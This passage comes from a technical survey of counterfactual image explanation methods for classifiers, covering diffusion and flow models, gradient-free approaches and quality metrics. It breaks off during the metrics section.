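ACE restores the background once, after its search ends. SCE restores it after every gradient step, so the next step can compensate for anything the restoration removed.

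The locks force the second counterfactual to differ from the first. If a classifier responds to a person's hat, bow tie and background, and the first counterfactual removed the bow tie, the second has to leave it on and might remove the hat instead. With ACE or DiME, a developer can only run the search again with different random noise and hope for a different result. On CelebA, SCE turned "smiling" into "not smiling" in two ways, by covering the smile with heavy make-up and by outlining the face in black without touching the smile. For "blond", it either changed the colour of the hair or altered how masculine or feminine the face looked, which exposed a shortcut in the classifier.

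Finding $K$ counterfactuals in $T$ steps each takes up to $K \times T$ forward and backward passes through the diffusion model, plus as many forward passes for the restoration. In practice $K$ was one or two, because few photographs yielded more counterfactuals. SCE stops as soon as the label flips, whereas ACE usually runs for a fixed number of steps, but SCE requires training a surrogate first.

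The objection to robust classifiers, that the explanation describes a copy, also applies to a surrogate. Step 5 partly answers it by checking that every counterfactual also changes the original classifier's output. But the surrogate still guides the search, so the search might never find a feature that the surrogate failed to learn. Bender and colleagues tested the algorithm on faces, on faces with an artificial copyright tag, on tissue slides and on synthetic pictures of squares. On the squares, the search flipped only 2% of labels without the surrogate and all of them with it.

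### Masks that move with the edit

MaskDiME, by Guo and colleagues, returns to DiME's guided denoising with the fast one-step estimate, and repairs the damage with masks. At every step it computes the classifier's gradient at the current clean estimate and selects the pixels where it is largest, the top 5% for smiles and the top 10% for all other tasks. With $M_t$ for this mask and $\tilde z_{t-1}$ for the original photograph noised to the same level, the next noisy image is

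$$z_{t-1} = M_t \odot (\text{guided step}) + (1 - M_t) \odot \tilde z_{t-1}$$

Outside the mask, the picture matches the original photograph at each step as the noise is removed. A smaller mask, with a half or a quarter as many pixels, limits changes to the clean estimate in the same way. Errors in the estimate therefore can't spread across the whole face, and the mask can follow the edit as a smile extends from the lips to the cheeks. On CelebA smiles, the FID was 4.21 with a fixed mask and 0.71 with moving masks.

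MaskDiME needs no new training because it uses the same diffusion model as DiME. On 1,000 CelebA faces, it was more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, and it used about a tenth as much memory as ACE. It flipped at least 99.4% of labels on every data set, including the ImageNet pairs where DiME had failed. On street scenes, ACE's pictures were more realistic, with an FID of 1.02 against MaskDiME's 3.19. Guo and colleagues caution that with many classes the gradients are noisy and may misplace the mask.

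Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, question whether the noise level should change at all during the edit. At high noise the model can alter almost anything, including the background, and at low noise it may no longer be able to open a mouth. FiRe therefore picks one level in between and stays there. It mixes the photograph with noise,

$$z = (1 - r)\,x + r\,\epsilon, \qquad r = 0.4$$

and then repeatedly adjusts this one noisy image, up to 15 times. A network called Pixel Mean Flow, which has trained for exactly this task, turns the noisy image into a clean picture in a single pass. The choice of level matters. On CelebA-HQ, a sharper set of celebrity faces, the flip rate for smiles was only 87.3% at $r = 0.2$, and at $r = 0.6$ the FID rose from 1.98 to 8.14.

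Because all the changes pile up in the same noisy image, FiRe never closes a region that it has once opened for editing. A second mask with soft edges determines which changes show in the clean picture. The size $\eta_k$ of update $k$ depends on how far along the search is and how far the target probability $p$ still has to go. With $K = 15$ for the largest number of updates and $\eta$ for the full size,

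$$\eta_k = \eta\,\frac{k}{K-1}\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{0.85 - p}{0.85}\right)$$

Halfway through ($k = 7$), with $p$ at 0.425, both factors are one half, so the update is a quarter of full size. The first update is 0.3 of full size. The search stops once $p$ reaches 0.85. Without this stop, FiRe's pictures moved the classifier's output slightly further, but their FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47.

FiRe made 1,000 counterfactuals for CelebA smiles in 6.37 minutes, about a third of the time MaskDiME took on the same hardware. It also removed pacemakers from chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels, with a flip rate of 100% and an FID of 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME and 51.7 for DiME. But it needs its own generator for each data set, and training the CelebA generator took 20.4 hours on four graphics processors. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per thousand images, so a developer who already has a diffusion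 model would have to make nearly 100,000 counterfactuals to make up for the training time.

### Following a flow

A flow model is trained to predict the direction from noise to data. Its input is a mixture $z_r = (1-r)\,z + r\,\epsilon$ of a code $z$ and noise $\epsilon$, and its target is the difference $v = z - \epsilon$. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps as $r$ falls from 1 to 0. Following the predicted direction backwards turns an image into noise.

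*LeapFactual* uses both directions and needs no gradients. Its flow model receives each image's code along with the label that the classifier gave the image. To turn a 4 into a 9, the model first runs backwards with the label "4", which removes what makes the digit a 4 and leaves the slant and thickness of the strokes. It then runs forwards with the label "9", which adds what the images that the classifier labels "9" have in common. A complete "leap", made up of these two runs, would replace everything that belongs to the class, so *LeapFactual* takes small partial leaps, runs the classifier after each one, and stops when the classifier gives the target label.

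The method can also continue past that point, by going slightly further forwards than backwards. The paper calls the results reliable counterfactuals, and in an experiment on photographs of galaxies they were more useful as training data than ordinary counterfactuals. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data was 81.1% accurate. Adding a full set of ordinary counterfactuals to its training data, labelled with the target class, lowered the accuracy to 79.7%, probably because many images at a weak classifier's boundary don't belong to the target class. Adding the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. The extra distance is less clearly an advantage for explanation, because the image then shows more of what the class looks like in the data and less of where this classifier's boundary lies.

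On handwritten digits, *LeapFactual* reached the target in 98.7% of cases, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in the same latent space. On faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it succeeded in 70.6% of cases with five leaps and 99.3% with twenty. These experiments don't include DiME or its successors. The method needs only the classifier's labels, but the flow model has to be retrained for each new classifier because the labels change.

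Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, combine a flow model with the classifier's gradient. CLEAR works on the codes of a frozen autoencoder, starts with the same 40% share of noise as FiRe, and takes 20 steps towards the clean code. At each step, decoding $z_r + r v$ gives a clean picture for the classifier. The gradient gives a direction $u$ that favours the target class, and the flow model gives the direction $v$ towards a natural image. These often oppose each other. CLEAR splits $u$ into a part along $v$ and a part at right angles to it, and weakens the part along $v$ only when it points backwards:

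$$\hat u = u_\perp + (1 - \beta)\,u_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5}\right)\right)$$

Suppose $v$ points along the first of two axes and $u = (-7, 24)$. The cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$ is −7/25 = −0.28, so $\beta$ is 0.56. CLEAR keeps 44% of the opposing part, which gives $\hat u = (-3.1,\, 24)$. If the cosine were −0.5 or lower, CLEAR would remove all of the opposing part.

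In the experiments, CLEAR's correction was mild, keeping between 83% and 89% of the opposing part. Still, for smiles on CelebA-HQ, leaving $u$ uncorrected raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47, and always removing the opposing part lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%. As with LDCE's filter, the generator influences which of the classifier's responses appear in the picture. CLEAR interferes less than LDCE because it never discards the part of the gradient at right angles to the flow.

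An autoencoder also changes details that nobody meant to edit. ECED fine-tunes its decoder to limit this, which takes time. CLEAR keeps a moving mask of the regions that matter to the classifier, and at the end copies the original pixels into everything outside the mask. The background is then identical to the photograph, although a seam may show at the mask's edge.

### Results on the same data

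Researchers have compared these methods most often on smiles and on the three ImageNet pairs. The published figures are:

| Method | CelebA smiles: FID | Flip rate | CelebA-HQ smiles: FID | Flip rate | ImageNet pairs: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 97.2% | 18.1 | 97.0% | 0% |
| FastDiME | 4.18 | 99.0% | – | – | 14–20% |
| DVCE | – | – | – | – | 58–99% |
| ACE (L1) | 1.27 | 97.6% | 3.21 | 95.0% | 47–85% |
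| LDCE (text) | – | – | 13.6 | – | 81–99% |
| ECED | – | – | 7.56 | – | 98–100% |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 100% | 2.51 | 99.4% | 99.7–100% |
| FiRe | 0.69 | 100% | 1.98 | 99.9% | – |
| CLEAR | – | – | 2.18 | 99.6% | 99.9–100% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Sobieski and colleagues measured an FID of 33.1 for DVCE on horses and zebras, but Luu and colleagues, who used a different classifier, measured 124.9. Their own figure for ECED on CelebA-HQ also comes from a different classifier than ACE's. Methods that copy most of the photograph unchanged have an advantage on FID, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The newest methods don't always score best. On horses and zebras, Sobieski and colleagues' region-constrained method had an FID of 8.0, compared with 24.3 for CLEAR and 32.5 for MaskDiME, though it flipped slightly fewer labels.

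The speeds are also hard to rank. Zeng and colleagues found CLEAR 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME. These figures imply that MaskDiME is about 23 times as fast as DiME, whereas it was more than 30 times as fast on smaller pictures and other hardware. They didn't compare CLEAR with FiRe. The same group at the Technical University of Denmark developed MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR and ran all these timings, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

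### Choosing a method

MaskDiME is probably the easiest method to start with for a developer who has gradient access and an existing diffusion model. SCE suits someone who suspects several faults in one classifier, and *LeapFactual* suits someone who can only obtain labels. A mask is convenient when the suspected feature is a small object, but it can hide the classifier's dependence on lighting or overall colour. DiME's unrestricted edits may be more informative in those cases. The times in seconds in the table come from different hardware and image sizes.

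| Method | Access to the classifier | Training needed | Cost per image | Control over where edits fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Gradients | Diffusion model | About 1,830 denoiser calls for 60 steps | None |
| FastDiME | Gradients | Diffusion model | 2.5 times MaskDiME's | Mask of changed pixels |
| DVCE | Gradients | Diffusion model and robust classifier | 52 seconds | None |
| ACE | Gradients | Diffusion model | 184 seconds | Restores little-changed regions at the end |
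| LDCE | Gradients | Latent diffusion model | Well above CLEAR's | Drops patches where gradients disagree |
| ECED | Gradients and internal features | Latent diffusion model; decoder tuned for each image | 150 seconds | Heat map, fixed in advance |
| SCE | Outputs, plus the surrogate's gradients | Diffusion model and surrogate | Up to one denoising run and one restoration per step | Restores regions at every step; locks earlier changes |
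| MaskDiME | Gradients | Diffusion model | Under a thirtieth of DiME's | Mask recomputed at every step |
| FiRe | Gradients | One flow model per data set | 0.4 seconds | Growing mask for edits, soft mask for display |
| CLEAR | Gradients and internal features | Latent flow model | 1/2.5 of MaskDiME's | Moving mask; exact copy outside it |
| *LeapFactual* | Labels | Autoencoder or GAN, and a flow model for each classifier | Two flow runs per leap; about 20 leaps for faces | None |

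## Generating counterfactuals without the classifier's gradients

An outside auditor, or a job applicant who suspects that a company's software misjudged her photograph, can usually only submit images to a commercial classifier and read the labels or scores it returns. Neither can run DiME or MaskDiME, which need the classifier's gradients. An organisation may also have good reason to withhold gradients, because they can leak private data such as medical records, as *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* points out.

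A classifier's gradient indicates how to change an image to alter its classification. Without the gradient, a search method has to get this information elsewhere, for example from images the classifier has already labelled.

### TIME: an invented word for each class

*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* introduces TIME, which comes from the same three researchers as DiME and ACE. TIME uses Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from a written prompt. The model represents each word of the prompt as a vector of numbers, and TIME adds vectors for words that don't exist:

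1. Learn a context word. Add noise to images from the classifier's training set and give Stable Diffusion the prompt "A … picture", with the invented word in the gap. Adjust only that word's vector until the model predicts the noise well. The word then stands for what all the images share, such as being portraits of faces.
2. Run the classifier on the same images and sort them by the label it gives.
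3. Learn a class word for each label in the same way, from the images with that label only. The prompt now contains both the context word and the class word.
4. Take a photograph that the classifier labels "not smiling". Run the diffusion process backwards with the "not smiling" prompt, to find a noisy image from which the model would regenerate the photograph.
5. Denoise that image with the "smiling" prompt.
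6. Run the classifier on the result. If the label is still the old one, go back to a noisier image or strengthen the prompt, and try again.

Step 4 has to be exact, or the picture will change even where the two prompts agree. The usual way of running a diffusion model backwards is approximate. Each step should use the noise that the model predicts for the noisier image, which the backward run hasn't computed yet. TIME avoids this with EDICT, a procedure by Wallace and colleagues that keeps two copies of the image, $x$ and $y$, and updates each with the noise predicted from the other:

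$$\tilde x = a\,x + b\,\epsilon_\theta(y), \qquad \tilde y = a\,y + b\,\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x)$$

Both updates can be undone without any approximation. From $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$, the program computes $\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x)$ and solves for $y$, then computes $\epsilon_\theta(y)$ and solves for $x$. (A further step mixes the copies slightly.)

With exact recovery, many photographs turned out to be hard to change at all. TIME therefore exaggerates the difference between the two prompts. With $C_t$ for the target prompt and $C_s$ for the prompt of the original label, it replaces the predicted noise in step 5 by

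$$(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, C_t) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z, C_s)$$

Suppose $w = 3$ and the predictions for one value are 0.20 with the target prompt and 0.30 with the original one. The formula gives 4 × 0.20 − 3 × 0.30 = −0.10, which is below the target prompt's prediction by three times the difference between the two predictions. If the two predictions are equal, the formula returns that same value. For smiles, TIME first goes back 25 of 50 steps with $w = 3$. If that fails, it goes back 30 or 35 steps and raises $w$ to as much as 6.

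TIME needs only the classifier's predicted labels, and training its invented words takes hours, whereas training a generator takes days. But it also uses all of the classifier's training images, though not their original labels. An outside auditor would have to substitute similar images of her own and submit each one to the classifier.

The class word stands for whatever the images with a given label have in common, which may include features the classifier doesn't respond to. If most of the people the classifier labels "smiling" wear make-up, the counterfactual may add lipstick along with the smile, even if only the smile changed the label.

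### Directions that work for many images

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, start from a single photograph and look for a change that also works on others. Their generator is a diffusion autoencoder, which represents an image by two codes. A semantic code, typically of 512 numbers, holds most of the recognisable content. A noise code as large as the image holds small details such as the arrangement of strands of hair. The method leaves the noise code alone and edits the semantic code $z$ to lower

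$$L(z) = f(G(z)) + \lambda\, s(x, G(z))$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score for the original label and $s$ measures how different the two pictures look to people.

Since the gradient of $f$ is unavailable, Sobieski and Biecek use the gradient of a small proxy network instead. They shift the photograph's code by small random amounts, decode each shifted code into an image, and record the classifier's score and the visual difference. They then train the proxy, which has five layers, to predict both numbers from the code. Its gradient gives what they call the g-direction. For each new photograph, they try a series of step sizes along this direction, run the classifier on the resulting images, and keep the image with the lowest $L$.

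The proxy also supplies further directions, called h-directions, from the curvature of $L$. They are the eigenvectors of its matrix of second derivatives, sorted by the absolute size of the curvature. Take an invented code with three numbers, for which the proxy has learned

$$L \approx -z_1 + 2z_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} z_3^2$$

At $z = 0$ the slope lies entirely along $z_1$, which gives the g-direction. The curvature is 4 along $z_2$ and −1 along $z_3$, so $z_2$ ranks first among the h-directions. But moving either way along $z_2$ raises $L$, while moving along $z_3$ lowers it. A highly ranked direction may therefore not lead to a counterfactual, and the method relies on trying different step sizes to find out whether it does. The visual difference $s$ also affects the ranking. It is smallest at the original photograph, so it adds curvature there but no slope. As a result, an h-direction may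 partly show where the picture changes fastest instead of where the classifier's score does.

Sobieski and Biecek report that one g-direction, found from one photograph, can change the classifier's decision across an entire data set. The h-directions transfer less well as their rank falls, but they make the explanations more varied. The experiments covered celebrity faces and chest X-rays. The step size varies between images, and a long enough step towards, say, an older face might flip many labels, so a high rate of transfer is impressive only if the steps are short.

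The method needs the classifier's scores. With labels alone, every variant of a photograph far from the decision boundary would get the same label, and the proxy would have nothing to learn from.

### Edits proposed in words

DiffEx, the method of Kazimi and colleagues, uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to generate a hierarchy of attributes that could be changed in a photograph. For faces, the hierarchy might contain "beard" and, below it, particular styles of beard. An off-the-shelf diffusion model edits the photograph to change these attributes, and the classifier is then run on the edited versions. This step needs only the classifier's outputs, and the diffusion model does not have to be trained for that classifier.

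*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) presents DeX, a method that uses descriptive tags instead of an edited picture. DeX explains why a classifier labels a photograph "private" and not "public", a distinction people often disagree on. One model describes the photograph in a paragraph, and a second reduces the description to tags such as "woman" or "romantic moment". DeX then considers removing every combination of up to three tags, so a photograph with seven tags has 7 + 21 + 35 = 63 combinations.

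DeX removes the tags in an embedding space where pictures and texts have comparable vectors. It subtracts the vector of a neutral phrase ("a photo of object") from the vector of a phrase with the tags, scales the difference to length one, and subtracts the result from the photograph's vector. If the classifier labels the new vector "public", the tags are an explanation. For a photograph of a driving licence, one explanation was "license, woman, issuing agency". DeX favours combinations of tags that keep the new vector close to the original and produce a confident classification, and it shows three that differ from each other.

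DeX uses no gradients, but it needs more than the usual access to a classifier's outputs, because the classifier has to accept a vector instead of a photograph. It would not work with a commercial service that accepts only image files. In the experiments, the classifier was a linear function of the embedding.

On two data sets, DeX found at least one explanation for 99.4% and 92% of the photographs that the classifier had correctly labelled "private". An earlier method, CounTEX, could reach 100% on both, but often altered more than 50 concepts to do so. As a baseline, Baia and Cavallaro added random noise to the vectors. With 200 random vectors per photograph, at least one flipped the label for 22% of photographs in the first data set and 46% in the second. Counting only flips with a confidence of at least 0.7 reduced these figures to 3% and 26%. On the second data set, a changed label is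 therefore weak evidence that the removed tags mattered, unless the classifier also gives the new label high confidence.

### A concept layer that still uses gradients

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the concepts into the generator. Its method, C-VCE, uses a diffusion model whose middle layer is trained to predict labelled attributes, such as "smiling" and "young", from the noisy image. To make a counterfactual, the user changes one of these predictions, for example "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the rest of the network denoises the image accordingly.

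This sounds as if it needs no classifier gradients, but C-VCE does use them, to decide where the edit may go. At each step it estimates the clean image code, computes the gradient of the classifier's prediction with respect to that code, and marks the positions where the gradient is large. Inside this mask $M$ the model follows the edited concepts. Outside it, C-VCE replaces the predicted noise by

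$$\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\hat x}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

where $\hat x$ is the original code. This is exactly the noise that would turn the original into $x_t$, so removing it leads back to the original.

The paper is inconsistent about which classifier supplies the gradient. Its abstract describes a classifier built into the generator, while the overview of the method refers to an external one. If the gradient comes from the generator's own concept layer, the picture explains that layer, and an external classifier only checks the result.

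For smiles on CelebA, C-VCE changed the label in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE that works in a compressed space. C-VCE's average change per pixel was 31% smaller. The two methods differed much more when Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, who almost never have one in the training data. The DVCE version changed the label in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues regard C-VCE's result as preserving the data's correlations. It is a drawback in an explanation, because the classifier evidently responds to beards on women, and someone who used only C-VCE would conclude that it doesn't.

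### Dictionaries of directions

DiDAE, the method from *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, takes the vector that a foundation model produces for a picture and edits one component at a time. A foundation model is a large network trained for general use, such as CLIP, which gives pictures and captions comparable vectors. A diffusion decoder turns the edited vector back into a picture. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) extend the method and describe three ways to obtain the components, which they collect in a "dictionary". If the training images have labelled attributes, a rotation can align components with those attributes. Without labels, the components can be the directions in which the vectors vary most. The third way is to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns thousands of components, only a few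 of which are active in any one picture.

To explain a classifier, DiDAE fits a linear function $P(z) = w^{T}z + b$ to the classifier's outputs on a set of images. The first version then moved a component twice the distance to the linear boundary. The extended version moves it to the edge of its range in real images, and uses the boundary only to check whether the move crossed it. In the earlier example, $w = (2, 1)$, $b = 0$ and $z = (1, 1)$, so $P = 3$. Suppose the first component ranges from −1 to 2 in real images and the second from −0.5 to 2. Lowering the first to −1 gives $P = -1$, which crosses the boundary, but lowering the second to −0.5 gives $P = 1.5$, which doesn't. The first version would have lowered the second component to −5, far outside its range.

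DiDAE needs scores from the classifier and full access to the foundation model, which can be public. The classifier can be built on a different model. In one experiment, the classifier used features from DINOv3, while the dictionary and decoder used CLIP.

The method can also search a whole dictionary for the components that a classifier uses. It fits the linear function so that most components get a weight of zero, edits images along the rest, and runs the real classifier on the decoded pictures. It counts a flip only if the label changes and the foundation model's output shows that the intended component moved the right way. These checks rejected many predicted flips. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, the linear function predicted 309 flips for a component that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", but only 4 passed both checks. For a component showing a jet of water,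 92 of 444 passed. The search was right to find this component, because Bender and colleagues had deliberately made the water jet a shortcut in the training data.

### Results on the same data

Tests of the newest gradient-based methods do little to show how the two families compare. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, leave TIME out of their tests of FiRe because TIME relies on text as well as on the classifier. The paper on TIME reports results similar to those of earlier gradient-based methods on CelebA-HQ faces, and Sobieski and Biecek report better results than TIME on the same faces.

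*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* compared its gradient-free method, DiDAE, with several alternatives and found that the best of them, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), performed better. It counted a flip only if a second network, trained from scratch to imitate the classifier, also changed its label, which excludes many adversarial examples. On a classifier of blond hair, SCE produced such flips for 92.0% of images and DiDAE for 42.0%. The paper describes SCE as slightly ahead, which understates the gap on this measure.

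The extended study repeats the comparison with more data and an improved DiDAE. It includes a plain diffusion autoencoder (DAE), which moves every image in the same direction for a given classifier. The first three numeric columns give the share of all generated counterfactuals that changed both the classifier's label and the second network's. Diversity measures how much two counterfactuals for the same image differ.

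| Method | Gradients used | Squares | Blond hair | Tissue slides | Diversity, blond hair | Images per second, blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | None | 0% | 53.6% | 41.8% | 0% | 15.6 |
| DiDAE | None | 81.9% | 58.9% | 58.3% | 71.8% | 14.3 |
| DiME | Classifier's | 8.0% | 19.5% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 0.02 |
| ACE | Classifier's | 1.2% | 25.0% | 19.0% | 20.1% | 0.03 |
| FastDiME | Classifier's | 6.9% | 8.4% | 34.6% | 29.1% | 1.5 |
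| SCE | Surrogate's | 92.1% | 96.5% | 43.0% | 22.8% | 0.02 |

The figures for DiME and ACE are far below their usual flip rates on faces, because here a flip counts only if a second network also predicts the new class. The classifiers are also unusual. In the blond-hair training data, for instance, sex predicted the label in 98% of cases.

Given these results, we can no longer say that gradient-free methods generally score lower. DiDAE beat DiME, ACE and FastDiME on all three data sets, and it beat SCE on the tissue slides. SCE flipped many more labels than DiDAE on blond hair, but Bender and colleagues discount part of that lead because SCE often painted masks and textures onto the faces, which fooled both networks without looking like a change of hair. DiDAE's pictures were more useful than SCE's as training data for repairing the classifier on blond hair, but less useful on squares.

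The comparison has several weaknesses. SCE's rate on squares was 36.0% in the first study and 92.1% in the second, so the figures depend heavily on the set-up. Sidney Bender is the first author of the papers on both SCE and DiDAE. The study ran SCE only once on faces and tissue slides, and it didn't run TIME, Sobieski and Biecek's global counterfactual directions or *LeapFactual*. Bender and colleagues used the DAE as a proxy for these three methods because, they argued, each produces a single direction of change per classifier. That isn't accurate for Sobieski and Biecek's method, which uses h-directions to provide several. The DAE's 53.6% on blond hair suggests that one direction can work for about half of a data set, though the DAE used a fixed step size and might have done better with a step size chosen for each image.

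The table also shows that a method can use gradients without having access to the classifier's own. SCE follows the gradients of a surrogate trained on the classifier's outputs, much as Sobieski and Biecek follow those of their proxy. An auditor with output access could therefore use SCE too, if the service lets her submit enough images to train the surrogate. But SCE is slower than DiDAE, which was about 700 times as fast on blond hair, though only 17 times as fast on tissue slides.

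### Features that nobody names

The attributes named in a prompt come from people's ideas about what separates two classes, or from a language model trained on their writing, but the classifier may use other attributes. If DiffEx edits beards, glasses and hair colour when the classifier responds to the blur behind the face, the label may never change. The auditor then knows only that changing those attributes, as this generator draws them, wasn't enough to change the label. A successful edit can also mislead her, because a generator that adds a beard may broaden the jaw too, and the jaw may be what changed the label.

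DeX can miss even an obvious feature. One photograph in Baia and Cavallaro's experiments shows six people around a table. The written description mentioned the people, but the language model that extracted the tags listed only objects such as furniture, cups and backpacks, so DeX never tried removing the people. Baia and Cavallaro suspect that in these data the mere presence of people was enough to make a photograph "private", in which case DeX probably left out the main reason for the decision.

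Methods that learn their directions from images can find features that aren't on any list, but a person still has to interpret them. Bender and colleagues ran DiDAE on a classifier of freight and passenger cars, using a public dictionary whose components had been named automatically. The components that mattered included "bin", which changed the body of the car, and "tracks", which represented a central view down a receding railway line. Many edits along "tracks" rebuilt the whole scene, often leaving no car in it, and the classifier labelled the empty track a freight car. Someone who saw only the name would have thought that rails anywhere in the picture had this effect.

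Methods that use text prompts to look for failures also risk testing the classifier on pictures it was never meant to handle, as *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* argues. If a classifier mislabels a dog wearing glasses, this may only mean that its training data contained no such dogs.

An auditor can guard against some of these errors with control edits, which only take more queries. If she suspects that beards matter, she can have the generator change something irrelevant by a similar amount, or shift the code in random directions, as Baia and Cavallaro did with their vectors. If these edits flip the label about as often as the beard edits do, the beard probably isn't the reason. She can also run a second method that doesn't need a list, and add any change she recognises in its pictures to the list used by the first.

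## Measuring the quality of a counterfactual

An auditor who compares beard edits with control edits is counting flips, and papers on counterfactual images nearly always report the same count. The flip rate, which some of them call validity, is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of photographs for which a method attempted a counterfactual and $N_{\text{flipped}}$ is the number of results that the classifier assigned to the target class. A low rate means that many decisions remain unexplained. A high rate proves little, because an adversarial attack also flips almost every label. So would a method that ignored the photograph and always returned the same typical picture of the target class, as Bender and colleagues point out in their 2026 study.

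Flip rates from different papers are also hard to compare. In the 2026 study, each method had two attempts at every photograph, and only the attempt with the higher probability for the target class counted. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of flipping the label, this rule would raise the flip rate to 75%.

### Realism

Most papers measure realism with the FID, which compares the features that a network called Inception computes for two sets of images. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of these features, and the subscripts $o$ for the originals and $c$ for the counterfactuals, the distance is

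$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_o - \mu_c \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_o + \Sigma_c - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_o \Sigma_c}\bigr)$$

With only one feature, this would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Edits that moved the mean from 5 to 6 and the standard deviation from 2 to 1.5 would give 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would score 0, the best possible value.

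FID favours methods that copy most of the photograph. The split FID (sFID) reduces this advantage by dividing the photographs into two halves, comparing the originals in each half with the counterfactuals in the other, and averaging the two results. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, DiME's FID was more than five times that of ACE's L1 version, but its sFID was only 37% higher. Some of that narrowing is automatic, because the two halves show different people and so differ even before any editing. Luu and colleagues add that the sFID depends on how the images are divided.

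Both distances describe a set of pictures rather than a single explanation, so Bender and colleagues report no FID in their 2026 study. A few badly distorted faces among a thousand may hardly affect either distance.

### Closeness

The L1 distance is smaller for edits that change few pixels or change them only slightly. In the earlier example of a linear smile classifier, adding invisible noise gave an image much closer to the original by this measure than repainting the mouth did.

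LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares a pretrained network's activations on matching patches of the two images. Despite its name, it is a distance, so lower values mean more similar images. It agrees fairly well with human judgement, but a low value doesn't rule out an adversarial example, which also looks unchanged to people. Jeanneret and colleagues instead used LPIPS to compare two counterfactuals of the same photograph, where a high value is good because it indicates variety.

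Other measures count changes in named attributes, such as "young" or "wearing lipstick". Rodriguez and colleagues introduced one for faces, the mean number of attributes changed. It uses a separate network to estimate the probability of each attribute, then counts the attributes whose probability crosses a threshold between the original and the counterfactual. A lower count is better, which favours edits that change few attributes. But a real smile also lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth, and CelebA lists these as separate attributes, so a convincing smile can score worse than a faint one.

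The correlation difference, from the DiME paper, accounts for such links. It compares how strongly each attribute is correlated with the target attribute before and after the edits, and adds up the absolute differences. A low value means the edits preserve the usual links between attributes. That isn't always desirable in an explanation, because a classifier may respond to a smile even without the features that normally accompany it.

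Counterfactual transition (COUT) measures how much of an edit the classifier needs. The procedure starts with the original and copies in the counterfactual's pixels in $T$ groups, beginning with those that changed most. If $p_0, \dots, p_T$ are the probabilities of a class along the way, the area under their curve is

$$A = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \frac{p_i + p_{i+1}}{2}$$

and COUT is the area for the target class minus the area for the original class. It lies between −1 and 1. Suppose there are two classes and four groups, and the probability of "smiling" goes 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. The areas are 0.75 and 0.25, so COUT is 0.5. If it goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, the areas are 0.3 and 0.7, and COUT is −0.4. Both edits end at 0.9, but the first needs only a quarter of its pixels to flip the label.

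A small adversarial patch could therefore get a COUT close to 1. But a two-class counterfactual that stops at the decision boundary never gives the target class a probability above 0.5, so it can't score above 0, even if it is the smallest possible change.

Luu and colleagues collected these results for smiles on CelebA-HQ. Higher is better only for COUT:

| Method | FID | sFID | Attributes changed | Correlation difference | COUT |
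|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 0.65 |
| ACE (L2) | 6.93 | 22.0 | 1.87 | 2.21 | 0.59 |
| ACE (L1) | 3.21 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 2.61 | 0.55 |
| ECED | 7.56 | 24.9 | 1.32 | 5.08 | 0.84 |

The number of attributes changed and the correlation difference put the four methods in exactly opposite orders. A paper that reported only one of them could make either DiME or ECED look best. (ECED explained a different classifier from the others, which Luu and colleagues mention when discussing its poor correlation difference.)

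A very low count can also be a warning. ECED's edits to make faces older or younger changed 0.84 attributes on average, so the attribute network detected no change in at least 16% of the pictures. If the list of attributes includes age, the network did not detect even the intended change in those pictures.

### Checking flips on a second model

None of these measures excludes a picture that looks realistic, stays close to the original and still exploits an accident in the classifier's weights. In 2025, Bender and colleagues therefore tested whether each flip carries over to a second model. They start a new network from different random weights and distil the classifier into it, which means training it to reproduce the classifier's outputs. Then they run the counterfactuals through this copy. The non-adversarial rate is

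$$\text{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

A copy can match the classifier's outputs only if it learns the features the classifier uses, including shortcuts. If a smile classifier relies on lipstick, removing the lipstick should change the copy's label as well. The second model must be a copy because a network trained on true labels from balanced data might ignore lipstick, and the test would then reject a faithful counterfactual.

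The denominator of the non-adversarial rate contains only successful flips, so a method that flips three labels in a hundred can have a perfect rate. Multiplying this rate by the flip rate gives the combined yield, the share of all attempts that flip both networks. The previous section compared DiDAE with gradient-based methods on this measure.

Three more formulas from the 2025 paper concern what has changed in the picture. The dominant-feature rate requires a data set in which two features compete to determine the label:

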